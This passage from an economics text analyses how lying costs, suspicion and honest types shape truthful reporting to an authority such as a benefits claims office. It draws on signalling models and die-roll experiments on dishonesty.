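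Small private differences in taste are therefore harmless if they are weaker than people's tendency to lean towards the response that suits them. That seems plausible for training programmes, where a bad match also wastes the claimant's time, but less so for cash. Goodwill does not always help, though. In Barton's example, a broker sells insurance policies with nested levels of cover, and a slight concern for the customer can prevent persuasion that would be possible without it.

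### When the authority has a little information

Arieli and colleagues keep preferences fixed and give the authority a tiny amount of private information about the individual's type. With two types, the individuals' best equilibrium survives every such change only if it involves no communication or one of the reports sometimes reveals a type for certain. A request for programme 1 reveals the type, so the programme equilibrium survives.

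The authority can even use the information in place of its coin. Suppose it has a record, hidden from claimants, that correctly identifies which programme suits each of them 51 times in 100. When someone asks for programme 2, the authority grants it if the record agrees and refuses about 98 percent of the time if it doesn't. People suited to programme 1 still have an expected payoff of 1 from either request. Those suited to programme 2 expect about 1.04 from asking for it, because the record is slightly more likely to support them, so even a record this weak gives them a reason to tell the truth.

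But such information can also be harmful. In another of their examples, two types are equally likely, and the authority can adopt a policy suited to either type if it is at least 60 percent sure of that type. The individual gets 3 from the policy for the first type, 4 from the policy for the second and 1 if the authority adopts neither. However, if the authority is at least 80 percent sure of the first type, it prefers a harsher policy that gives the individual 0.

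If the authority has no signal of its own, the individual can get 3. To avoid the harsh policy, she must never let the authority become too sure that she is of the first type, so both types have to send both reports. Once the authority has its own signal, the two types expect different signals, so they can no longer both be indifferent between the reports at a payoff of 3. In another equilibrium, which remains, the individual gets 1 after one signal and 3 after the other, whichever report she sends. She averages 2 if both signals are equally common, but if the first is far more common, she gets little more than the 1 she would get without reporting.

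## What a cost of lying changes

In every game so far, a false report has cost the individual no more than a true one, but real claimants often lose something by lying. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, lists three sources of this cost: random checks that lead to penalties, the time and effort of falsifying information, and a dislike of lying.

A lying cost depends on the truth as well as on the report, because a claimant who ticks the box for "entitled" bears it only if they aren't entitled. An application fee costs both types the same, so it can't separate them if they value the grant equally. Schooling can't separate types in Spence's model either if it is equally costly for all of them. Kartik draws the same distinction between lying costs and burned money in *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, since burning money costs every type the same.

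### The claims office with a price on false claims

Suppose the grant is worth g to a non-entitled claimant, and she loses c by ticking "entitled", whether or not she gets it. Suppose also that an entitled claimant would slightly dislike denying her entitlement. As before, p is the share of claimants who are entitled, and q is the posterior probability of entitlement at which the office becomes willing to grant a claim.

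If c is at least g, even a certain grant isn't worth the lie. Both types tick the true box, the office believes them, and the equilibrium is separating. (When c equals g the non-entitled are indifferent, and we can assume that they are honest.)

If c is below g, full honesty can't be an equilibrium, because if the office believed the forms, a claimant would gain g − c by lying. When the prior p is at least q, everybody ticks "entitled" and the office grants every claim, so the equilibrium is pooling.

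When p is below q, neither extreme is stable. If all the non-entitled lied, the office would refuse everybody, and they would be paying c for nothing. If none of them lied, the office would grant every claim and lying would pay. In equilibrium some of them lie and the office grants some of the claims. The non-entitled must be indifferent, so if r is the share of claims the office grants,

rg − c = 0, which gives r = c/g.

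The office must be indifferent too, so its posterior after "entitled" must equal q. If x is the share of the non-entitled who lie,

p / (p + (1 − p)x) = q, which gives x = p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p)).

| | Entitled share p below q | Entitled share p at least q |
|---|---|---|
| Cost c below g | partial pooling: some of the non-entitled lie, and the office grants some claims | pooling: all of them lie, and the office grants every claim |
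| Cost c at least g | separation | separation |

Babbling is not an equilibrium when lying has a cost. If the office ignored the forms, claimants would gain nothing by lying and would still bear the cost, so they would all tick the true box. The forms would then reveal every claimant's type, and the office would do better to read them.

This argument uses the entitled claimants' slight dislike of denying the truth. Without it, there is still an equilibrium for p below q in which everybody ticks "not entitled" and the office would refuse anyone who ticked the other box. But the D1 test, which had no effect on free reports, now rejects it. An entitled claimant would gain from ticking "entitled" if that brought any chance of a grant, while a non-entitled one would gain only if the chance were above c/g. The office should therefore conclude that an unexpected tick comes from someone who is entitled.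 (For p at least q, similar reasoning rejects an equilibrium in which everybody ticks "not entitled" and gets the grant.)

It also matters that liars lose c even when the office refuses them, as they do when c is a guilty conscience or the effort of forging a document. Suppose they lost it only if they got the grant, as with a fine that falls only on recipients. A lie would then be worth r(g − c), which is positive for any r above zero, so everybody would lie whenever the office granted any claims. With p below q, the office would go back to refusing everybody.

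### Who gains from a higher cost

In the running example, p is 0.3 and q is 0.6. Suppose g is 10 and c is 4. Of every 1,000 claimants, 700 are not entitled, and 200 of those (about 29 percent) lie. The office receives 500 forms marked "entitled", of which 300 are true, and grants 40 percent of the 500.

| Cost c | Liars per 1,000 claimants | Claims granted | Entitled who get the grant | Liars who get the grant | Office's loss per claimant |
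|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | at least 200 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 200 | 20% | 60 | 40 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 200 | 40% | 120 | 80 | 0.6 |
| 8 | 200 | 80% | 240 | 160 | 0.6 |
| 10 or more | 0 | 100% | 300 | 0 | 0 |

Between 0 and 10, a higher cost does not reduce lying. If c rises from 4 to 8, lying is no longer worthwhile at the old grant rate, and some liars give up. But the remaining claims are then more credible, so the office grants more of them, which makes lying worthwhile again. The process ends with as many liars as before, but the office grants twice as many claims, so twice as many liars get the grant. The office's belief about each claim is still 0.6, so it trusts the forms more only in the sense that it acts on them more often.

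A tougher penalty increases wrongful grants but cuts wrongful refusals from 180 to 60, so an official's verdict on it would depend on which error they counted. For the office the two effects cancel out exactly, and its loss stays at 0.6, the same as without a form. The non-entitled gain nothing either, because the average benefit of a lie equals its cost. Only the entitled claimants benefit from a cost between 0 and 10.

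Entitled claimants also receive most of the refusals. When the cost of lying is 4, the office refuses 180 entitled claimants and 120 liars. The liars are no worse off than if they had told the truth, but the entitled claimants lose a grant they should have had. Lying stops abruptly when the cost reaches 10.

If the grant becomes more valuable while c stays the same, the office grants a smaller share of claims, but the number of liars doesn't change. That number depends on how many claimants are entitled, because the office's posterior stays at 0.6 only if there are two false claims for every three true ones. If 10 percent of claimants are entitled, about 7 percent of the others lie. If half are entitled, 67 percent of the others do. So when hard times make more people eligible, more people lie, even though nobody has become less honest. If the office raises its threshold to 0.8, the share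 who lie falls to about 11 percent, and the office still grants 40 percent of claims.

When 70 percent of claimants are entitled, a cost below g achieves even less. The office grants every claim, all the non-entitled lie, and each of them loses c. Raising c from 2 to 8 makes them worse off without helping anyone.

### Does the mixture last?

In the two-need game, partial pooling was a dividing line, and people who learned from experience would move away from it. Here the mixture partly corrects itself, because when more people lie, the office grants fewer claims and lying becomes less attractive. *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* (Kane and Zollman, 2015) compares this to matching pennies, a game in which one player wants two coins to match and the other wants them to differ, so the losing player always has a reason to switch.

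The same pattern appears in Spence's model of education. Wagner's *The Dynamics of Costly Signaling* studies it with outputs of 1 and 2, where schooling costs a less able worker e. If e is below 1, it is too low to separate the two types, but there is a mixed equilibrium in which employers take schooling at face value with probability e, and the less able enrol with a probability equal to the share of able workers. As in the claims office, the cost determines how far employers trust the signal, and the prior determines how many people send it misleadingly.

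Wagner then models learning in large populations. If people imitate whoever is doing better, behaviour near the equilibrium mixture circles around it without settling, but if they switch to the best reply to current behaviour, it converges to the mixture. Under imitation, an office would see waves of lying followed by waves of refusals, and the equilibrium would describe only the centre of that cycle.

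Kane and Zollman simulate the Sir Philip Sidney game with a young animal that is either needy or healthy, using 1,000 random sets of payoffs and 1,000 random starting points for each set. They find that partly honest signalling evolves much more readily in games where it is possible than fully honest signalling does in games where full honesty is possible. Equilibria without signalling persist in both papers because sending the signal lowers the payoff of honest senders too, so no sender has a reason to signal to a receiver who ignores it.

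Real claimants also differ in what a lie costs them. If c is spread evenly between 0 and 8 in the claims office, the 29 percent with the lowest costs lie. The office must keep the liar with the highest cost, about 2.3, indifferent between lying and telling the truth, so it grants only 23 percent of claims, compared with 40 percent when everybody's cost is 4. Most liars now gain from lying. The average dislike of lying is therefore a poor guide to how far the office can trust a claim, because that depends on the people who mind lying least.

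### People who never lie

Some people may refuse to lie however much they would gain. Suppose a share h of the non-entitled are like this, while the rest have a cost of lying of 4 and value the grant at 10.

| Share h who never lie | Share of the others who lie | Claims granted | Office's loss per claimant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29% | 40% | 0.6 |
| 50% | 57% | 40% | 0.6 |
| 80% | 100% | 100% | 0.42 |
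| 90% | 100% | 100% | 0.21 |

As with free reports, honest people change the outcome only when h is above five-sevenths. Below that, if half of the non-entitled never lie, the other half lie twice as often, so there are still 200 false claims per thousand claimants and the office learns no more than before. Above five-sevenths, the office grants every claim, and each liar gains 6.

People who never lie also change the map. The office can grant every claim once the entitled share p is at least

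q(1 − h) / (1 − qh).

With q at 0.6, that limit is 0.6 if everybody is willing to lie, about 0.43 if half never do, and about 0.23 if 80 percent never do. Above the limit, pooling is no longer complete, because the people who never lie tick "not entitled" and the office correctly refuses them. Full separation still requires the cost of lying for everyone else to be at least g.

### When need comes in degrees

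A claimant in the claims office either lies or doesn't, but someone who reports how much help she needs can also exaggerate a little. Kartik adds a lying cost to Crawford and Sobel's model, where need t can be anything from 0 to 1 and the individual wants t + b. If she reports the figure m, she loses an extra k(m − t)², where k measures how strongly she minds lying. She can also add a comment in her own words, which carries no lying cost.

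Suppose first that everybody is honest and the authority believes them. Someone who overstates her need by e gets e more aid. Her loss from too little aid falls from b² to (b − e)², a gain of 2be − e², and the lie costs her ke². However large k is, the gain exceeds the cost if e is small enough, because e² is then tiny compared with e. Her best lie is e = b/(1 + k), which is above zero for any finite k, so full honesty is not an equilibrium.

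Reports could still reveal everybody's need if people exaggerated in a predictable way. Let ρ(t) be the figure that someone with need t writes. To make the authority think that her need is slightly higher, she must write a slightly higher figure. She has no reason to do so if the extra cost of the lie just cancels the gain in aid, which requires

ρ′(t) = b / (k(ρ(t) − t)).

The denominator contains the size of her exaggeration, ρ(t) − t. When this is close to zero, ρ must rise very steeply. As the exaggeration grows, the marginal cost of lying increases and ρ rises more gently. If someone with no need honestly reports 0, the exaggeration grows from zero towards b/k as need increases.

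With b = 0.05 and k = 0.5, that limit is 0.1. Someone with need 0.04 writes about 0.1, and someone with need 0.40 writes about 0.50. The authority knows how much people exaggerate, so it reads 0.50 as 0.40 and gives the right amount of aid. Kartik calls this *inflated language*. Nearly everybody bears the cost of lying even though nobody deceives the authority, much as Spence's able workers bear the cost of schooling that teaches them nothing.

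To distinguish herself from people with lower needs, someone with need 0.95 would have to write 1.05, but the form stops at 1. Kartik proves that this limit prevents some people from distinguishing themselves in this way, whatever the value of k. He studies equilibria in which needier people never claim less than others, which a stricter version of D1 selects. In these equilibria, people with low needs reveal them through inflated figures, and everybody above some cutoff writes 1. In the example, the cutoff is about 0.88, and everyone above it gets 0.94, the average need in the group.

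| Lying cost k (bias b = 0.05) | Exaggeration approaches | Share of claimants in the top group | Remaining variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no fixed amount | 53% | 0.016 |
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 20% | 0.0007 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 12% | 0.00015 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 7% | 0.00003 |
| 4 | 0.0125 | 2% | under 0.000001 |

The first row is Crawford and Sobel's most informative equilibrium, which has three ranges. Even a moderate lying cost removes most of the uncertainty that this equilibrium leaves the authority with. A lying cost can also make reports informative when costless reports would not be. With b = 0.3, costless reports carry no information in any equilibrium, but if k is 0.25, the fifth of claimants with the lowest needs reveal those needs through their reports, and the rest all report 1.

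The lying cost also affects whether the authority should ask for reports. If the authority let claimants choose their own aid instead, each would take b too much and the authority would lose b², or 0.0025 when b is 0.05. That is less than the 0.016 it loses from asking when lying has no cost, but more than the 0.0007 it loses when k is 0.25. Kartik's calculations show that asking is better for every bias once k is at least 0.25.

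When k is very small, the top group can include everyone. With b = 0.05 and k below about 0.002, there is an equilibrium in which everybody writes 1, including people with no need. The figure then gives no information about need, and only the free comment beside it does. People use the comment to say which of Crawford and Sobel's three ranges they belong to, as they would if k were zero.

Kartik also considers claimants who can decline to give a figure at no cost, when all of them want to seem as needy as possible. The equilibrium survives if the authority assumes that anyone who declines has no need. As k falls to zero, everybody claims the greatest need and the authority learns nothing, as in cheap talk. As k rises without limit, exaggeration disappears and the authority learns each claimant's true need, as it does when claimants can prove facts about themselves.

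*Pre-auction strategic communication* (2026) has a similar equilibrium, although its top group understates their type. Bidders below a threshold report their true type, and everyone above it reports the threshold.

### Why two types can separate and a continuum can't

A lying cost of 10 made everybody in the claims office honest, but no cost is high enough to do this in Kartik's model, because people there can tell small lies. A non-entitled claimant in the claims office has only one possible lie, and it carries the full cost of 10. In Kartik's model, someone with need 0.40 can claim 0.41 at almost no lying cost.

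We can see the change by letting possible needs lie d apart, with the same costs as in Kartik's example. Claiming the next need up brings d more aid and costs kd², so honesty is an equilibrium if

b² ≤ (d − b)² + kd², which simplifies to b ≤ (1 + k)d/2.

With two needs, 0 and 1, the limit on the bias rises from 1/2 to (1 + k)/2, so a large enough k makes people honest for any given bias. But if k is fixed, the limit shrinks towards zero as the gap d between needs shrinks. With b = 0.05 and k = 1, honest reporting is an equilibrium exactly when needs are at least 0.05 apart.

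Kartik's result also depends on the cost of small lies. In his formula, the first small exaggeration costs almost nothing, which seems right for a penalty that grows with the size of the misstatement. But some people may feel as bad about a small lie as a large one. If any false figure costs F, everyone is honest when F is at least b², the most that a believed lie can gain. With b = 0.05, a cost of 0.0025 is enough to make everyone honest, which even a very strong objection to large lies can't do if small ones cost almost nothing.

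### A scale without a top

In *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007) study needs with no upper limit and reach a seemingly opposite conclusion, that an equilibrium revealing every type exists for any k above zero. Individuals inflate their reports as in the bounded model, and their exaggeration again approaches b/k, but there is always a higher figure they can report.

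The two results are consistent. Kartik and colleagues point out that the share of types in the top group shrinks towards zero as the scale grows. With b = 0.05 and k = 0.5, for example, the top group is about 0.12 wide, which is 12 percent of a scale from 0 to 1 but only 1.2 percent of a scale from 0 to 10.

A form can also accept figures above the greatest possible need. If needs end at 1 but people can report up to 1.1, everybody in this example has room to exaggerate by 0.1, and the reports can reveal everyone's true need. Kartik mentions this exception to his theorem and adds that it fails if k is too small, because people would then have to exaggerate by more than the form allows.

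Without a top, a smaller lying cost makes reports more wasteful but no less informative. Each person who exaggerates by b/k loses k(b/k)², or b²/k. With b = 0.05, that is 0.005 when k is 0.5 and 0.25 when k is 0.01. Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026), in *Truth and Deception*, find the same pattern in a related model: as the lying cost approaches zero, reports approach full revelation, while inflation and its cost to the individual grow without limit. They remark that someone in this position would probably refuse to report if she could. When the lying cost is exactly zero, full revelation is impossible.

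Credulous officials can have the same effect as a cost of lying. Suppose one official in ten believes whatever he reads, and claimants don't know which kind they will get. In one of Kartik and colleagues' examples, every claimant exaggerates by b divided by the share of credulous officials, which is 0.5 when b is 0.05. The sceptical officials subtract 0.5 and learn the exact need. The credulous official gives 0.5 too much, which is far more than the claimant wants, so she doesn't exaggerate further. In the claims office, claimants always want a larger grant, so credulous clerks only encouraged lying.

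### Why the authority underestimates honest people

Once the authority expects exaggeration, it also discounts truthful reports. With b = 0.05 and k = 0.5, people with need 0.30 usually write 0.40, so the authority gives 0.30 to someone who truthfully writes 0.40. She should get 0.40 and would like 0.45. Writing 0.50 adds a lying cost of 0.005 but gets her 0.40. Her total loss is about 0.007 if she exaggerates and 0.022 if she tells the truth.

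In Sobel's terms, the true figure is deceptive here, but the exaggerated one the authority expects is not. Bertomeu and Cheynel likewise argue that a literally true message can mislead a receiver who expects bias, and that a predictable bias misleads nobody. A person with need 0.40 who wants the authority to know her need therefore has to exaggerate, even if she doesn't want extra aid, because the authority would take the true figure as a sign of lower need.

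If many people never lie, the authority should discount less. Suppose a share h of people always write their true need, and consider the middle of a long scale on which all needs are equally common. If the others exaggerate by δ, the authority subtracts the average exaggeration, (1 − h)δ, from every figure. Someone who exaggerates then gets hδ more than her need, so she has less to gain from going further. Setting her remaining gain equal to the extra cost of lying gives b − hδ = kδ, or

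δ = b / (k + h).

| Share h who never lie (b = 0.05, k = 0.5) | Exaggeration by the others | Aid to an honest person | Aid to someone who exaggerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| almost none | 0.10 | 0.10 too little | the right amount |
| 25% | 0.067 | 0.05 too little | 0.017 too much |
| 50% | 0.05 | 0.025 too little | 0.025 too much |

Honest people therefore benefit from one another's presence, because the more of them there are, the less the authority discounts each report and the less everyone else exaggerates. But they also make exaggeration profitable, since the authority can no longer tell honest people from exaggerators and gives both the same aid for the same figure.

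The discount may also vary along the scale. Kartik and colleagues describe a model by Blanes in which types follow a bell curve and the sender may be someone who always tells the truth. The higher the report, the more the receiver doubts that the sender is truthful. High needs are rare on such a curve, so a very high figure is more likely to come from someone with a lower need who is exaggerating. As a result, an honest person with an extremely high need faces the most suspicion.

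Punishing literal falsehood more heavily would reduce exaggeration, and therefore how much the authority discounts honest people's reports. Bertomeu and Cheynel identify a drawback when the form's wording fits people's circumstances poorly. A form might ask how many days a claimant was unable to work, when her illness mostly made her miss half-days. In their model, individuals also dislike leaving the authority with a false belief, so they adjust their literal answers to correct for the poor wording. A higher cost of lying discourages these corrections as well as exaggeration, so reports become less biased but also less informative.

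## The wish to look honest: what experiments show

To measure how much people mind lying, an experimenter needs a private fact that people gain by misreporting, and has to know how often each answer would be true. A die roll that only the participant sees meets both requirements.

### A die that nobody else sees

In *Lies in Disguise*, Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2008) had students in Zurich each roll a die in private and report the number on a computer. A report of 1 to 5 paid that many Swiss francs, worth about 80 US cents each at the time, and a 6 paid nothing. Only the first roll counted, but the instructions invited students to keep rolling to check that the die was fair, so the number left showing on the die did not reveal the first roll.

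Although nobody could catch an individual liar, the group's reports show how much lying went on, because a fair die produces each payoff one time in six. Among 389 first-time participants, 35.0 percent claimed 5 francs, 27.2 percent claimed 4, 12.6 percent claimed 3, 11.6 percent claimed 2 and 7.2 percent claimed 1. Only 6.4 percent reported the roll that paid nothing.

If nobody lies to get nothing, the 6.4 percent who reported the roll that paid nothing were honest. About one in six honest people would roll that number, so honest people make up about six times 6.4 percent, or 39 percent, of the group. By a similar calculation, at most 22 percent would claim 5 francs whatever they rolled.

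Of the students, 27.2 percent claimed 4 francs, though a fair die lands on 4 only 16.7 percent of the time. Some students therefore lied but claimed a franc less than they could have. This is puzzling, because if lying bothered people equally whatever the size of the lie, every liar would claim 5.

Modesty explains little of this. When 34 students chose a payment between 0 and 5 francs without rolling a die, 85 percent took 5. The students also didn't seem to be weighing small differences in money. When reporting a 4 paid 4.90 francs instead of 4, the reports didn't change significantly, and 32 percent still claimed the full 5. Tripling all the payments made no significant difference either.

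A claim of 4 francs may just look more honest than a claim of 5. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi paid other students to guess what people had reported. Students new to the experiment guessed on average that 17 percent had claimed 4 francs, which is what honest reporting would produce, and that 28 percent had claimed 5. Students who had taken part before guessed 23 percent for 4 francs and 48 percent for 5, so claiming 4 hides a lie better from people who are new to the experiment.

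### Ninety experiments

Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2016), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, pooled 90 studies of this kind, with 44,390 participants in 47 countries. They put all reports on one scale, where 0 means a group earned what honest people would earn and 1 means everybody claimed the maximum. The average was 0.234, so people took about a quarter of what they could have gained by lying. In an experiment that pays at most a dollar, and where honest people would earn 50 cents on average, participants would earn about 62 cents.

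The pattern from Zurich recurs nearly everywhere. People report better-paid outcomes more often, but there are always some who report the worst one. In almost all the six-outcome experiments, more people claim the second-best outcome than would get it by chance.

The evidence on how experience affects honesty is mixed. Among 111 students in Zurich who took part at least twice, the share claiming 4 or 5 francs rose from 52 percent the first time to 77 percent the second. In the pooled data, repeated reporting is associated with slightly more honest reports. The two findings may not conflict, because returning for another session is different from reporting many times in one sitting, but it is unclear what a claimant learns from filling in the same form every year.

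### Why suspicion depends on what others do

Several theorists have explained the partial lies by assuming that people dislike being thought liars. Unlike guilt, the strength of this dislike as a deterrent depends on other people. A report is suspect only to the extent that liars choose it, and liars choose partly by avoiding reports that look suspect. *Signaling motives in lying games* (Fries, 2024) therefore describes suspicion as an equilibrium outcome.

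In an example with two outcomes, claiming the good one pays 1. Anyone who claims it falsely loses some amount to a guilty conscience, and this amount is spread evenly between 0 and 1.5 across people. Everyone who claims the good outcome, truly or falsely, also loses an amount equal to S, the probability that the claim is a lie.

Let p be the share of people who have the good outcome and x the share of the others who lie. Bayes' rule gives

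S = (1 − p)x / (p + (1 − p)x).

People with the bad outcome lie if their aversion to lying is less than 1 − S, so x = (1 − S)/1.5. The two equations depend on each other, and solving them together gives the equilibrium.

| Share with the good outcome | Share of the others who lie if only conscience matters | Share who lie if suspicion matters too | Chance that a good report is false, with suspicion |
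|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67% | 22% | 67% |
| 60% | 67% | 50% | 25% |

When good outcomes are rare, most people who claim one are lying, and the suspicion this creates deters others from claiming one. A liar attracts less suspicion when good outcomes are common, because many people are truthfully reporting them. If conscience alone kept people from lying, their willingness to lie would not depend on how common good outcomes were.

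Abeler and colleagues tested this by having people draw from an urn and report the result. When they raised the share of well-paid draws from 10 to 60 percent, the share of people who lied rose by almost 30 percentage points. This rules out models in which people care only about money and the lie itself. It doesn't prove that people lied more because claiming a well-paid draw looked less suspicious, since a dislike of earning less than others, or of disappointment, could produce the same rise.

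### Hiding among the second-best

With a die, suspicion spreads the lies over several numbers. Khalmetski and Sliwka (2017), in *Disguising Lies*, assume that an individual who reports a payoff of m has utility

m − l (if the report is false) − η × (probability that a report of m is false).

Here l is her own aversion to lying, which doesn't depend on the size of the lie, and η measures how much she minds suspicion. In equilibrium, people whose true number is at or above some cutoff tell the truth, while those below it either tell the truth or claim a number at or above it. Liars must be indifferent between the numbers they claim, so each extra franc must bring 1/η more suspicion.

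For example, let η be 4 francs, and let 22 percent of people have a lying cost below 1 franc, 44 percent below 2 and 67 percent below 3. In equilibrium, half of the claims of 5 francs and a quarter of the claims of 4 are false. Suspicion takes 2 francs off the value of claiming 5 and 1 franc off the value of claiming 4, so either claim is worth 3 francs. Someone who rolled a 3 gets 3 francs without suspicion by reporting honestly, so she doesn't lie. Someone who rolled a 1 gains 2 francs by lying, and does so if her lying cost is below 2.

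This is partial pooling, because an authority can trust every report of 3 or less, but higher reports come from both honest people and liars. If people faced only a fixed lying cost, the authority could also trust a report of 4, because every liar would report 5.

Khalmetski and Sliwka show that making people more ashamed of looking dishonest reduces lying but spreads the remaining lies over more numbers. If people mind suspicion enough, liars report every number except the lowest, so the authority can be sure only that people who report the lowest number are honest. A stronger dislike of lying itself, regardless of the size of the lie, narrows the range of numbers that liars report.

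In the model of Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg (2016), a paper also called *Lies in Disguise*, an individual has no qualms about cheating itself but loses θ times the amount of money others think she got by cheating. Full honesty can't be an equilibrium, because observers would then suspect nobody and everyone would claim 5. If everyone claimed 5, observers would think that each person had cheated by 2.5 francs on average. Claiming 0 earns nothing but avoids all suspicion, so everyone claiming 5 can be an equilibrium only if 5 − 2.5θ is at least zero, or θ ≤ 2.

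When θ is above 2, there is an equilibrium in which nobody understates her number and everyone who rolled less than a given number is equally likely to claim it. Its predictions for θ = 3 appear below, beside the example with η = 4.

| Payoff reported | Students in Zurich | Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg, θ = 3 | Example with lying costs, η = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 1.8% | 5.6% |
| 1 | 7.2% | 5.4% | 9.3% |
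| 2 | 11.6% | 10.7% | 13.0% |
| 3 | 12.6% | 17.9% | 16.7% |
| 4 | 27.2% | 26.8% | 22.2% |
| 5 | 35.0% | 37.5% | 33.3% |

Both come fairly close, so we can't tell from the distribution of reports whether conscience plays a part. But the model without conscience has two weaknesses. It has many other equilibria, including, for any θ of at least 1, one in which everybody reports 0. And since an individual's true number doesn't enter her utility, she is indifferent between honesty and lying, so the equilibrium is open to the same objection as influential talk under transparent motives. A small lying cost removes that second problem, because people then strictly prefer the truth to any lie that would serve them equally well.

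The models also differ on how the size of the payments affects lying. In Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg's model, tripling the payments triples both the gain and the shame, so behaviour need not change. In Khalmetski and Sliwka's model, higher payments always lead to more lying.

### When the experimenter can see the truth

If the experimenter knows the true number, claiming a 4 instead of a 5 does not hide a lie, and an honest 5 attracts no suspicion. So if people tell partial lies to avoid suspicion, these lies should become rare once a computer draws and records the number. If people instead have a fixed aversion to lying, partial lies should be as common as before.

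Khalmetski and Sliwka report that Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel (2018) found partial lies to be significantly less frequent when the experimenter could verify each report than when the experimenter could not. Abeler and colleagues similarly found significantly less overclaiming when the computer kept a record, even though the procedure prevented the experimenters from linking reports to names. They conclude that people want both to be honest and to look honest. Only two of the explanations they considered fit all their results, and both combine these wishes.

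An older experiment, however, found no clear evidence that people care about looking honest. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi had some students take their winnings out of an envelope of coins, seal the rest in a second envelope and drop it into a box at the door, so that nobody could know who had claimed what. If students cared about the experimenter's opinion, more of them should have taken all 5 francs this way than when the envelopes stayed on their desks. The shares were 33 percent and 29 percent, and the difference wasn't significant.

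Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg reply that other studies did find an effect of anonymity. In a coin-tossing experiment by Conrads and Lotz, people told the most profitable lie more often when reporting was more anonymous. Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg also suggest that people may judge themselves as an observer would, even when nobody is there. That's plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since a null result from an anonymous experiment would no longer count against it. The comparison with recorded outcomes is better evidence, because recording changes what an observer could infer from the report.

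Fries reviews further tests of whether people care how believable their report is. Gneezy and colleagues also made the highest number rarer, and liars then reported a wider range of lower numbers, as the theory predicts. Feess and Kerzenmacher (2018) let only some of the people whose virtual coin landed on the worse side claim the better one. When more people were able to lie, a smaller proportion of those who could lie did so.

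### Suspected of a lie, or of being a liar

People may worry less about a single lie than about what it implies about their character. In Fries's example, students write to a professor on the day of an exam, saying they are ill. Some are ill, some are lying because of a family emergency, and some just want to avoid the exam. Students who strongly dislike lying will lie only in an emergency, if at all. If emergencies become more common, the professor should think better, on average, of the students who write, even if she still suspects that many of them aren't ill.

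How people respond to learning how much others lie should depend on why they want to look honest. If they only want others to believe their report, they should lie less when others lie more, because the report becomes less credible. If they care about their character, a lie may also seem less shameful when everyone tells it. Abeler and colleagues raised people's estimates of how many others would claim the good outcome by more than 20 percentage points, and behaviour hardly changed. Fries points to experiments that gave people real figures on lying and also found no average effect, but only because people who had underestimated how much others lied became more likely to lie, while those who had overestimated it became less likely. Of these two motives, only concern about one's character can explain that pattern.

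The two motives also lead to different predictions about what happens when some people who would never lie join the group. Their presence makes a favourable report more believable, which encourages the others to lie if they mind only being suspected of lying. In Fries's model, where people care how their character is judged, the others lie less, because the newcomers also make liars look worse by comparison and this effect outweighs the first. Fries does not test this prediction but describes an experiment that could, even if nobody's true number were known to the experimenter.

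There is some direct evidence that observers judge character from such reports. Bašić and Quercia (2022) found that people were less willing to employ or lend money to someone who had reported a high die roll.

### When somebody has to decide

In a die-roll study, the experimenter acts as the authority and pays whatever people claim. In other experiments, such as Cai and Wang's from 2006, a second participant reads the report and chooses a response, as in the theory. Cai and Wang found that people reveal more than the theory predicts, which economists call *overcommunication*.

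A small game from Blume, Lai and Lim's (2017) survey of such experiments helps show what could cause it. The game, retold here as a story about aid, has three equally likely levels of need and three levels of aid. The first number in each cell is the individual's payoff and the second is the authority's.

| | High aid | Middle aid | Low aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| High need | 8, 8 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Middle need | 9, 5 | 8, 8 | 0, 0 |
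| Low need | 0, 0 | 9, 5 | 8, 8 |

People with middle or low need would like one level of aid more than they should get, but not two. Honest reporting isn't an equilibrium, because both groups would claim the next level up. In one equilibrium, people with high and middle need both say "high" and get high aid, while those with low need say "low". Here the authority earns 7 on average, compared with 8 if it knew everyone's need.

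One explanation for overcommunication is that some people dislike lying. A lie gains only 1 point here, so anyone whose dislike of lying outweighs that point tells the truth. Another is that people don't think far enough ahead. Someone who expects the authority to believe her will claim the next level up, without considering how it will interpret such claims. Some may think even less far ahead and simply report their actual need, and an authority that doesn't think ahead will believe them.

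These explanations have different implications for the authority. If half of all individuals are honest from conviction and the rest claim one level too much, the authority does best to take every report literally. If people are honest only because they haven't yet seen the advantage of lying, the authority's losses from trusting them will grow as they learn.

Reports can be more truthful than the standard equilibrium predicts and still leave the authority worse off, even if it trusts them only as much as they deserve. With half of the individuals honest, the authority's average payoff is (8 + 6.5 + 6.5)/3 = 7, the same as when nobody minds lying. With 40 percent honest, it is 6.8. Honest people with middle need make reports of middle need credible, so people with low need, who would otherwise have identified themselves, claim middle need to get more aid.

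The die-roll results show that limited reasoning can't be the whole explanation for honesty. A student alone with a die has nobody to outguess and can see that a 5 pays most. In *Why do people tell the truth?*, López-Pérez and Spiegelman (2012) designed an experiment in which none of the other motives economists had proposed would lead anyone to tell the truth. More than a third of participants told the truth anyway, which the paper attributes to a dislike of lying for its own sake.

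But limited reasoning may well add to the effect when there is a receiver. Blume, Lai and Lim point out that the equilibria of Crawford and Sobel's model aren't an obvious way to use language. An individual would have to state which of several unequal ranges her need falls in, and the instructions don't specify where the ranges begin and end. It is more natural to state the number she has seen, perhaps with something added. Games with a receiver let the experimenter see exactly who lied, but, as Abeler and colleagues note, they make motives harder to identify.

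### From a few francs to a benefits claim

With two equally likely outcomes, a score of 0.234 would mean that about 23 percent of the people with the bad outcome lied. In the claims office where 30 percent of claimants are entitled, the same rate would produce 164 liars among the 700 claimants who are not entitled. The office can grant every claim as long as there are no more than 200 liars, so claimants must not be much less honest than people in experiments.

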